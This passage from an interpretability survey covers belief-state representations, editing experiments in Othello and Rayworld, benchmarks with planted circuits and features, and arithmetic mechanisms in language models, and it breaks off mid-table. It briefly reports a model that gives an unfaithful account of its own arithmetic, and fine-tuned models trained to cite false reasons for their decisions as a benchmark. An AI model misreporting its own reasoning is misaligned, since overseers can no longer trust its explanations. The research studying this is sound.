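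Suppose a simulator always starts a token at corner A of a square and moves it repeatedly through B, C, D and back to A. It prints 0 when the token is at A or C and 1 when it is at B or D, so the output is 010101... The simulator has four states, but the output has only two causal states, because the latest symbol determines all later ones. After "0" the token is at A, and after "010" it is at C, but both histories continue 1010... An observer could work out the corner by counting symbols, but this would not improve any prediction. A network could therefore predict the output perfectly without representing which corner the token is at. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) uses the same output as an example of a process with two causal states.

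In the orbit simulations, a planet's mass determines how strong the force on it is but hardly affects its path. A model can therefore predict the path accurately without representing the mass.

Othello is a favourable case for finding the true state, because the colour of nearly every disc can affect some later move. Even so, the causal state can be coarser than the board. If one empty square remains and the player to move can legally take it, the last move will be the same whatever the colours of most other discs.

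A network may also keep more than the causal state. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a looser definition of state, which includes any summary that predicts the future as well as the full history does, even if it contains extra information. The theory describes the information a perfect predictor needs, so it gives a lower limit on what researchers should find.

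### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves in an Othello game determine the board. In many other worlds, the observations leave the state uncertain, and the best a predictor can do is assign a probability to each possible state. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers represent these probabilities, which together are called a *belief state*.

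One example is a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees "01" can be sure that the random bit comes next. After "10", the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These two belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol, which is 0 half the time. They give different predictions for the symbol after that, which is certain to be 0 if the observer saw "01" but has only a one-in-four chance of being 0 if the observer saw "10".

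For their main experiment, Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and prints the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with 90% probability and moves to each of the others with 5%. It then prints the letter that matches its new state 85% of the time, and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time. If η lists the observer's current probabilities, and the matrix *T*⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of printing *x* while moving from one state to another, then after seeing *x* the probabilities become

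η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of η*T*⁽ˣ⁾).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. It gives the following beliefs:

| Letters seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| A | 85.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| A, A | 97.5% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A, B | 35.5% | 59.3% | 5.2% |

Each row is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Every new letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller region, shifted towards one corner, and the next letter does the same to that region. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The theory predicts this shape before anyone trains a network.

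Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone. They then looked for a linear map from its final activations *a*, a vector of 64 numbers, to the correct beliefs *b*:

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*.

The mapped activations reproduced the fractal closely, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. Fitting the map on 20% of the inputs and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. Shuffling which belief went with which input made the map send everything to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone had not produced the fractal.

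Here the network represents the probabilities that the letters justify, not the hidden state itself. After "A, B", the process may be in state A while the activations encode a 36% chance of it. A readout of that probability can be faithful to the network without revealing the true state. A probe trained to name the state would often be wrong even on a perfect network, because the letters do not determine the state, so the ceiling, in Garg's terms, is below 1.

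The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, point out that for Mess3 the beliefs and the next-letter probabilities can each be calculated linearly from the other. A linear probe therefore cannot show which of the two the network represents, and any good predictor has to produce the next-letter probabilities.

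Shai and colleagues also tested a process that avoids this problem. It generates two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. An observer can be in 36 different belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs in the network closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (*R*² = 0.95), and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). But the beliefs could be recovered only by joining the activations from all the layers, which also gives the linear map many more parameters to fit. They mention that Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so optimal prediction doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will find them.

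A network trained only to predict the next symbol may not need to keep distinctions that affect only later ones. Shalizi and Crutchfield note that predicting a limited stretch of the future can require less information than the causal state contains. Shai and colleagues argue that a distinction dropped now may be needed later. This argument is strong for a recurrent network, which carries forward only its memory. A transformer has access to all the earlier symbols at every step, so it could ignore a distinction until a prediction depends on it. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is less clear.

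Their study also did not test whether the network uses its beliefs. Balcells and colleagues later edited belief states in language models reading the output of such processes, and the predictions shifted towards those the new beliefs implied.

### Same information, different formats

The theory specifies what information a predictor needs but not how a network should store it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five small processes running at once, each described by a three-dimensional belief vector. Tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes were independent, both formats allowed perfect prediction, and the network used about ten dimensions although it had room for more.

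They then linked the processes so that tracking them separately lost some predictive information. Early in training, the networks still used the separate format, adding dimensions only gradually. An imperfect predictor's representation therefore depends on its inductive bias as well as the task's requirements. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) found a similar separation for two processes that influence each other, with an *R*² of at least 0.992 for the beliefs about both.

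The data may not identify one true set of hidden states, because infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate exactly the same output. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) gives the example of a process whose smallest generator uses the mathematics of quantum states. The activations of ordinary networks trained on its output matched beliefs about that generator better than beliefs from a classical approximation. A researcher who simulated the process another way and probed only for that simulator's states could have missed the simpler description.

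### Four versions of Othello

In October 2026, Brodjian and colleagues used causal states to explain why researchers can edit a network's state in some worlds but not in others. They trained the same eight-layer transformer, with about 25 million parameters, on each of several worlds. Every network predicted almost as well as is possible in its world, so poor prediction cannot explain a failed edit.

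They used the three editing methods described earlier for standard Othello: *gradient steering* with a two-layer probe, the *inverse map* from states to activations, and the smallest change that gives a linear probe the desired reading, which they call *pseudoinverse injection*. If the linear probe computes *f*(*z*) = *Wz* + *b* from the activations *z*, and *s*\* is the desired state, pseudoinverse injection sets

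*z*\* = *z* + α*W*⁺(*s*\* − *f*(*z*)),

where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W* and α is the strength of the edit. With α = 1, the probe reads exactly *s*\*.

Two scores measure the result. The *Edit Index* is the score from −1 to +1 used earlier, which covers only the part of the output that the edit should change. If *d*_new is the edited prediction's distance from the correct output for the new state, and *d*_old its distance from the correct output for the original state, then

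Edit Index = (*d*_old − *d*_new) / (*d*_old + *d*_new).

*Edit Fidelity* looks at the whole output:

Edit Fidelity = 1 − (error after the edit) / (error without the edit),

with both errors measured against the correct output for the new state. A value of 0 means the edit was no better than doing nothing. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if its index is at least 0.4 and its fidelity at least 0.25.

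For example, flipping D5 from black to white in the opening position used earlier changes White's legal replies from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. Suppose the edited network gives 5% to C6, 15% each to B5, D3 and F5, and 25% each to C4 and E6. The ideal prediction is 20% for each of the five legal moves. The Edit Index, calculated over C6, B5, D3 and F5, is 0.59. If the unedited prediction was perfect for the original board, the Edit Fidelity is 0.76.

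The researchers simplified Othello in two ways. One change lets players place a disc next to any disc of their own, including diagonally, without trapping anything. The other stops trapped discs from flipping. In the table, the first two columns of numbers show the share of errors a linear probe removes, compared with always guessing each square's most common state. The remaining columns show Edit Indices.

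| Rules | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the network | Pseudoinverse | Gradient | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, flips | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

Probes decode the board well in all four games, but the edits get worse as the rules get simpler. The two middle values for the pseudoinverse method vary a good deal between training runs, but the method misses the threshold for success in both games. Without flips, the high decoding scores are little evidence about the network, because a probe on the list of moves does just as well.

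The last row is the clearest case of a causal state coarser than the simulator's state. The four starting discs form a checkerboard, in which neighbours in a row or column have opposite colours and discs on the same diagonal match. A player therefore cannot trap discs diagonally and can trap only a single disc in a row or column. The new disc lands two squares from another of the player's own, which continues the checkerboard. Since discs never flip, each square has the same colour in every game, and the network can compute the legal moves from which squares are occupied and whose turn it is. An edit that puts a white disc on a black square tests a difference that never occurs in training.

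With adjacent placement and no flips, the legal moves do depend on colour, so the failure there needs another explanation. A model could still predict them without tracking the whole board. It could record, for each empty square, whether a black disc touches it and whether a white one does, because these facts and the player to move determine all later legal moves. Brodjian and colleagues did not test for this summary, but it fits their hypothesis that simpler rules allow representations simpler than the board.

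A transformer may also not need to assemble a board if it can look up each disc's colour in the list of moves. In the same game, the inverse map's index rose from −0.03 to +0.40 when the researchers edited the activations at the move that placed the disc as well as at the latest move. The index also reached +0.86 when they trained the map only on positions after 20 moves, but the map then failed when it was the other player's turn. So the network carries information about colour that an edit can change, but not in a form that works throughout the game.

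These comparisons show that the rules affect editing, but the causal-state explanation remains a hypothesis because Brodjian and colleagues did not calculate how much coarser the causal states are under each set of rules.

### An edit that draws the answer

The second world, Rayworld, is closer to a video. Two discs move in straight lines at constant speed while an observer sends out a fan of 128 rays. Each ray returns the brightness of the first disc it hits, or 0 if it hits nothing. The network receives one row of 128 numbers per frame and predicts the next row. The simulator's state is eight numbers, the positions and velocities of the two discs, and an edit moves one disc to a random new place.

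A linear probe recovered this state with an *R*² of 0.87 and a two-layer probe with 0.97, but editing along the probes' directions failed. After pseudoinverse injection with α = 1, the linear probe's output matched the new position exactly, but the disc did not move in the predicted frame. Even at the best strength and layer, the Edit Index was −0.10, and gradient steering scored −0.16. The inverse map scored +0.59, with a fidelity of 0.66.

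The inverse map's edits probably work by writing a partly drawn next frame into the network, which seems to make its predictions by shifting recent frames along and gradually refining the result. Their success is therefore weak evidence that the network represents positions in some form the probes missed. When Brodjian and colleagues applied the output layer to the activations at every depth, a rough picture of the next frame appeared after the third layer and most of the final picture after the fifth. The inverse map's edits began to work at about the same depth. A separate network of the same size, trained to draw frames directly from the simulator's state, reached an index of +0.61 on its own, so the inverse map could do much of the drawing itself.

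A probe that is too powerful can compute a state that the network never computed. Similarly, an editor that is too powerful can compute part of the answer that the network should derive from the state. If the later layers only complete that answer, the edit shows that researchers can use the simulator's state to control the output, but not that the network has such a state.

This is less of a worry for standard Othello, where adding simple linear directions also works. The inverse map succeeds there only after the fourth and fifth layers. If the map had been inserting finished lists of legal moves, it should have worked in the later layers too.

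In a version of Rayworld with only eight rays, the researchers changed the probes' targets from exact positions to 30 bins based on which rays a disc lights up. The gradient steering score rose from −0.07 to +0.46. Evenly spaced bins that ignored the rays also raised it, to between +0.35 and +0.39, so much of the improvement comes from using bins at all. The network may still represent how the discs look rather than where they are.

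All these scores are for a single predicted step. In 32 test cases, the inverse map's index was +0.61 for the first frame but −0.63 for the next, because the transformer drew on the earlier frames, which still showed the disc on its old path. The edit lasted only when the researchers also changed those frames to match, whereas a real simulator would carry the new position forward by itself.

### Preparing for an unknown viewpoint

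If causal states are too coarse, making them finer should help. Barnett and Crutchfield extended the definition of causal states to worlds with external inputs, such as a camera's direction. Under their definition, two histories belong to the same causal state only if they predict the same future for every possible sequence of inputs. Allowing more inputs can split causal states but never merge them. For example, two arrangements of discs that look the same from one side may look different from another, so a predictor that has to handle both views must distinguish them.

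Brodjian and colleagues therefore trained networks on frames that each came from a different viewpoint. The network read a frame and computed its activations before receiving the next viewpoint. In the main version, the step that drew the next frame could use only those activations, while in a control version it had access to the whole history. The table gives the Edit Indices for the discs' exact positions.

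| Network | Pseudoinverse | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 rays, fixed viewpoint | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| 8 rays, unknown viewpoint, activations only | +0.55 | +0.42 |
| 8 rays, unknown viewpoint, whole history | −0.79 | −0.61 |
| 128 rays, fixed viewpoint | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 128 rays, unknown viewpoint, activations only | +0.20 | +0.14 |

With eight rays, both kinds of probe-based edit began to work. The gain disappeared when the network could look back at earlier inputs, as the theory predicts, because it could then select the relevant information after receiving the viewpoint. Showing more views did not have this effect on its own. In another version of Rayworld, five fixed observers made the positions much easier to decode, but the probe-based edits still failed.

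With 128 rays, the edits improved but remained well below the threshold, so the change does not always produce an easily edited state. The successful version also differed from the original in two ways, by adding unknown viewpoints and by forcing everything through the activations at a single step. The whole-history control shows that unknown viewpoints are not enough without that restriction. A network with the restriction but a fixed viewpoint would show whether unknown viewpoints are needed.

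## Testing interpretability tools on networks with planted answers

When researchers fail to find a simulator's state inside a network, their tools may have missed it. To test the tools, they need to know what the network contains. They can assume that it represents known facts about its world, such as the positions of the pieces on a chessboard, or they can build a network and choose what it contains.

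### Board squares as an answer key

A probe can find only facts that researchers label, whereas a sparse autoencoder looks for structure without labels. The standard design turns activations **x** into a list of feature strengths **f**, then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

**f** = ReLU(*W*₁(**x** − **b**₂) + **b**₁)

**x̂** = *W*₂**f** + **b**₂

Each column of *W*₂ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

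‖**x** − **x̂**‖ + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope each feature will match one thing the network represents, such as "the disc on D5 is mine". Cao and colleagues found such features useful for detecting illegal moves, but a feature can be useful without matching anything the network uses.

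An early experiment on Othello tested whether single autoencoder features could identify the state of a square. Linear probes identified 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state with an AUROC above 0.9, but the autoencoder had a feature for only nine. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which requires no knowledge of flips. Using an earlier layer and a more flexible autoencoder raised the number to 33.

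Karvonen and colleagues suspected that looking for one feature per square was too strict. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on each of two networks, one for chess and one for Othello, and scored them in two ways, both using F1. F1 combines precision *P* (how often a property holds when the feature is active) with recall *R* (how often the feature is active when the property holds): F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

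*Coverage* averages the F1 scores of the best single feature for each property of the board. *Board reconstruction* uses all the features that are at least 95% precise for some property. It predicts that a property holds whenever any of the features that are precise for it is active, then compares the predicted board with the real one.

Suppose one feature is active when the player owns both D5 and D6, another is active when the player owns D5 but not D6, and the two cases are equally common. The player owns D5 whenever either feature is active, but each feature is active in only half the cases where the player owns D5, so the coverage score for D5 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67. Together the features identify D5 perfectly, so the reconstruction score for D5 is perfect.

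| Best result | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders recovered most of the board without labels, but usually not one square at a time. The scores leave out empty squares and, in chess, pieces that have not moved. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post about the work, Karvonen reports that an autoencoder on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, scored 0.01 for reconstruction. Counting unmoved pieces would have raised this to 0.52.

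When a feature is missing, the tool may have failed to find it or the network may never have had it, and this answer key doesn't let us distinguish the two. Errors in reconstruction are probably the tool's fault, since probes read almost the whole board from the same layer. Coverage is harder to judge. If the network stores common arrangements of pieces instead of single squares, a perfectly faithful autoencoder would score well below 1, as Karvonen acknowledges. More abstract properties are harder still. The features identified whether an *en passant* capture was available with an F1 of 0.92, but whether the board contained a pinned piece with an F1 of only 0.20. The low score for pins may mean that the autoencoder missed the network's feature for them or that the network has none.

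The same doubt applies to more favourable verdicts on autoencoders. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) concludes that they give more robust insight into an Othello network than linear probes do, because probes mainly find whatever helps with classification. Knowing the true state of the board cannot establish whether this is right, because it does not reveal how the network divides the board into features.

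### Programs compiled into weights

Researchers had tested attribution methods, which score how much each part of an input influenced a network's output, by training networks on data in which they knew the relevant features. But a trained network may ignore some of those features or use others. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore set the network's weights by hand so that its mechanism was known.

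*Tracr* (2023) automates this for transformers with a compiler that turns a short, readable program into weights. One program returns, at every position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xaxx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A transformer can compute these in two steps. It first marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then uses an attention head to average the marks up to each position.

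Compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and their features do not overlap. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained new transformers to follow the compiled programs. They assigned each step of a program to a part of the new network, and trained it in three ways:

1. They ran the compiled and new networks on one input, replaced the activations for one step with those from another input, and trained the new network to give the same output as the compiled one.
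2. They made the same kind of replacement in parts with no assigned step, and trained the new network to keep its answer unchanged.
3. They trained the new network to give correct answers without any replacement.

If the first input is "xaxx" and the second is "aaxa", replacing the marks should change the last answer from 3/4 to 1/4, and replacing an unassigned part should leave it at 3/4. Networks trained without the second exercise got the answers right, but their unassigned parts also affected the output.

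Gupta and colleagues used 16 of these networks to test methods for finding a *circuit*, the set of parts and connections that carries out a task. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked connections in the planted circuit above other connections. A method called ACDC did best overall. The last column gives the chance that ACDC's score on one randomly chosen network is higher than the other method's score on another randomly chosen network, counting ties as half.

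| Method | How it searches | Chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes connections one by one and keeps those that affect the output | |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Learns which connections it can switch off | 54% |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients at several points | 56% |
| Subnetwork probing | Learns which components it can switch off | 74% |
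| Attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect from gradients at one point | 91% |

Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing performed better. But planting the answers may have affected the ranking. The trained networks had unusually small gradients, perhaps because training continued until they passed every replacement test. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the small gradients put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage.

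The answer key is not perfect either. When Gupta and colleagues set every activation outside the planted circuit to its average value, accuracy on the 14 classification tasks ranged from 63% to 100%. Changing so many activations at once may have pushed the networks outside their normal range, or the parts outside the circuit may contribute more than the answer key indicates.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) calls circuits known by construction the clearest source of ground truth for identifying circuits. Compact proofs, by contrast, certify a network's behaviour without identifying a unique circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 planted circuits, with 163 labelled parts, to test whether AI agents can explain what each part does. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested methods on a planted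 circuit and four real language models, and found that attribution methods and learned masks were best at locating circuits. Nobody knows the real models' true circuits, so they scored each circuit found in those models by how well it reproduced the model's behaviour.

### Thousands of planted features

Gupta and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders, because their networks had too few features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, dispensed with the network and generated activations directly. They chose 16,384 feature directions in a space of 768 dimensions and built each activation vector as

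**a** = Σᵢ *c*ᵢ**d**ᵢ + **b**,

where **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *c*ᵢ its strength, which is usually zero. About 34 features are active at a time. To imitate language, some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a broader "parent" feature, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that features are directions that add together, which is exactly true here. Yet none of the five designs recovered the features perfectly. The best, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 of about 0.88 when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared each learned feature with its closest planted one. Probes trained with labels reached 0.974, so the information was available.

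Reconstruction accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of the features. A design called Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best but had poor features. When the researchers packed the planted features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse.

One objection is that the autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features, a quarter of the total, so they could not find them all. The F1 score does not directly penalise missing features, but a small autoencoder can reduce its error by blending several planted features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that autoencoders for real language models are also smaller than the number of true features, so a good design should cope with this.

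Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the mismatch by planting 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and giving each autoencoder room for exactly 3,200. They also set how many features it used at a time. When all features were equally common, a design called TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was possible. Another design, BatchTopK, closely matched only three of the 3,200, even though its reconstructions captured about two thirds of the variation in the activations. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all of the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder's size therefore cannot explain all of its failures.

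Planted features can also expose bad tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked scores that researchers use on real language models, where the true features are unknown. One score measures how well deleting features removes a bias from a classifier. When the test deleted many features, autoencoders that had recovered the planted features less well tended to score higher. On a real language model, this score and a related one fell as the autoencoders trained.

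### Decision rules in a language model

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in a real language model. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to make yes-or-no decisions such as whether to buy a car. Each input had ten fields, such as colour and horsepower, and each copy learned a random decision tree that used one to four of them. A third of the copies also learned to state the correct reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons that cited irrelevant fields, and the rest learned only the decisions.

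The researchers then gave a second language model ten inputs, the copy's decisions on them, and the output of one interpretability tool. The second model had to write down the rule, and a third model used what it wrote to predict the copy's decisions on 90 new inputs. The table shows how often the predictions were correct.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No reasons learned | Correct reasons | False reasons |
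|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The reasons the copy gives when prompted | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (a refinement of gradients) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens (words favoured by middle layers) | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

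Asking the copies for their reasons worked best when they had learned to give correct ones. Otherwise, gradient methods did best, and the other tools added nothing reliable. Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools measure. Whether a field belonged to the planted rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in relevance patching scores, but at most 2.3% in the logit lens and autoencoder scores. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being scored, regardless of the rule.

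The gains from gradients are modest, though. A simple program that did not use the copies' internals and took a vote among decision trees consistent with the ten examples scored between 76.3% and 78.5%. Knowing the rule's form therefore helped about as much as seeing the gradients. With rules that used four fields, every method scored close to 60% or below, not far above guessing.

The comparison may also be unfair to the autoencoders and circuit tracing, because both relied on components trained on the original Gemma, before the researchers planted the rules.

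### Whether a planted mechanism is a fair test

The researchers who build these tests mostly concede that planted mechanisms are simpler than learned ones. *Tracr* says that nobody is likely to compile a full language model, and the networks in *InterpBench* each perform one small task. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know how many features a real network has or how much they overlap, and they warn that real networks may behave in ways nobody has thought to simulate.

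Several research groups argue that these tests set a minimum standard. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find the right circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument about autoencoders, and Zhong and colleagues make one about the tools they tested in *Pando*.

This argument is good if the planted case is easier in every respect that matters, but sometimes it is not. A method that works on an ordinary network could fail on *InterpBench* because of its small gradients, or on *Pando* because it uses components trained on a different version of the model. Benchmark builders therefore also need to show that tools behave similarly on planted and learned mechanisms.

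There is some evidence that interpretability tools behave similarly on tests with planted answers and on ordinary trained networks. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on ordinary trained networks, removed the parts it rejected, and measured how accuracy changed as ACDC became stricter. These changes had a correlation of 0.80 with those in their planted networks and 0.57 with those in *Tracr*'s. *SynthSAEBench* reproduces several patterns from real language models, including that Matryoshka sparse autoencoders learn good features but produce poor reconstructions.

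A tool's success on a planted mechanism is harder to generalise. In *Pando*, every field that matters is a word or number in the prompt, so a tool that scores each part of the prompt can identify it directly. In a chess network, the decisive fact may be that a knight is pinned, which can't be read from any single move in the input.

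## Which findings recur in large language models

Language models also add numbers, so researchers can check whether they use a mechanism already known from small networks. Nanda and colleagues concluded that a network trained on addition modulo 113 places numbers on circles and adds their angles, an algorithm called the Clock. A language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text and usually has to give the whole sum instead of a remainder, so it is not obvious that circles would help it.

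### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. In GPT-J, the activations for a number *a* had components that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one that grows steadily with *a*. The researchers therefore approximated the activations by a weighted sum of

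*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*), for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Going round a circle while moving along a line traces a helix, so they call this a helical representation.

The short circles help separate the answer from nearby numbers. Suppose a model scores candidates for 36 + 59 as the Clock does, giving each circle equal weight. With *T* = 100 alone, 95 scores only 0.002 higher than 94 and 96, a gap that a little noise would erase. Adding the other three circles raises its lead over every other number below 100 to at least 0.19. Numbers 100 apart still occupy the same place on all four circles, so the model needs something else, such as the line, to tell 95 from 195.

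To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model a sum such as 12 + 59, replaced the activations for 12 with the helix's approximation of those for 36, and measured how much the score for 95, the correct answer to 36 + 59, rose. In such tests, copying the real activations raised the score by up to 8.34 on average, compared with up to 7.21 for the helix and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. The helix therefore keeps most of what the model uses for addition. It did worse than a generic compression of the activations on multiplication, integer division and a simple equation, so the model may also represent numbers in other ways.

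In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock. But they could not isolate its defining step, in which the model multiplies the cosines and sines of the two numbers, and they note that small networks using the Pizza algorithm reach the correct angle in a different way. Their evidence that GPT-J represents numbers on circles is therefore much stronger than their evidence that it uses the Clock.

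### Rules of thumb for arithmetic

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, and concluded that they use no single algorithm for arithmetic. In Llama 3 8B, the team selected the 3,200 neurons that mattered most for each of the four basic operations. By their criteria, 91% of these followed a simple rule. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. No single rule gives the answer to 226 − 68, but many rules together favour 158.

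Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and by less on other problems. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support on the problems it got wrong.

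Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as only part of this larger collection. The two accounts overlap, because a neuron that responds to even numbers is both a rule of thumb and a feature with period 2. They differ on whether such neurons work together as parts of one calculation or contribute independently. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the categories of rules themselves, so the 91% shows that the neurons can be described in these terms, but not that the model is organised by them.

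In March 2025, Anthropic described on its Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced the answer back through features from a learned dictionary and found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum, ending in a feature for "near 92". The other combines a final 6 with a final 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Combining the two results gives 95. The first path has roughly the same function as the line in the helix, and the second has the same function as a circle with period 10.

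The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as citations of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year from the volume number. Volume 36 appeared in 1995, and the feature helps the model add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model uses the same piece of arithmetic in very different contexts.

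When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but the traced features showed that the model had used a different one, so its explanation was unfaithful.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 into February. Although language models represent the months as a circle in calendar order, Llama-3.1-8B does not find the answer by moving round that circle, which would be similar to how the small networks add in modular arithmetic.

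For each type of question, the researchers searched for a small set of directions in the activations that encoded the result. They then copied the activations along these directions from one prompt to another. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying from the question about August into an unrelated sum made it output 14. Such edits produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in more than 60% of cases. Copying from questions with totals of 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though both answers are March, so the model had not yet taken the remainder.

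The extra 100 is consistent with the circles that Feucht and colleagues found. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. The researchers suggest that the model does not represent the hundreds digit in questions about months because those questions never require it.

These edits also helped explain the model's mistakes. When it gave the wrong month, the copied activations still produced the correct total in 63% of cases. Given "twenty months after October", for example, the model could reach 30 but fail to convert it to June. Many of its errors therefore come from converting the total to a month rather than from the addition. Researchers have not yet separated errors in this way for the chess networks.

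Much of the addition depends on 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%. They are only part of the mechanism, since other layers deliver the two numbers and convert the total into a word.

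The neurons fall into groups, one for each period. In the group with period 5, for example, each neuron contributes an arrow on a circle, and together these add up to an arrow pointing to the sum's remainder modulo 5. This suggests that the neurons work together on one calculation, which the evidence for separate rules of thumb could not show. The model may still use other rules elsewhere.

Each neuron in this MLP also multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. On questions about months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons have one weighted sum that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the number to be added. This is the closest these studies come to finding the Clock's multiplication in a language model. On ordinary addition problems, though, both weighted sums depend on both numbers.

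The model does represent the months in a circle, but at the last token the circle appears only from about layer 22, after the model has done the addition. A readout of the circle accurately shows how the model represents months, but inferring the algorithm from it would lead to the wrong conclusion.

| Part of the Clock | Small networks, modulo 113 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers lie on circles | Yes | Yes, with a line for overall size |
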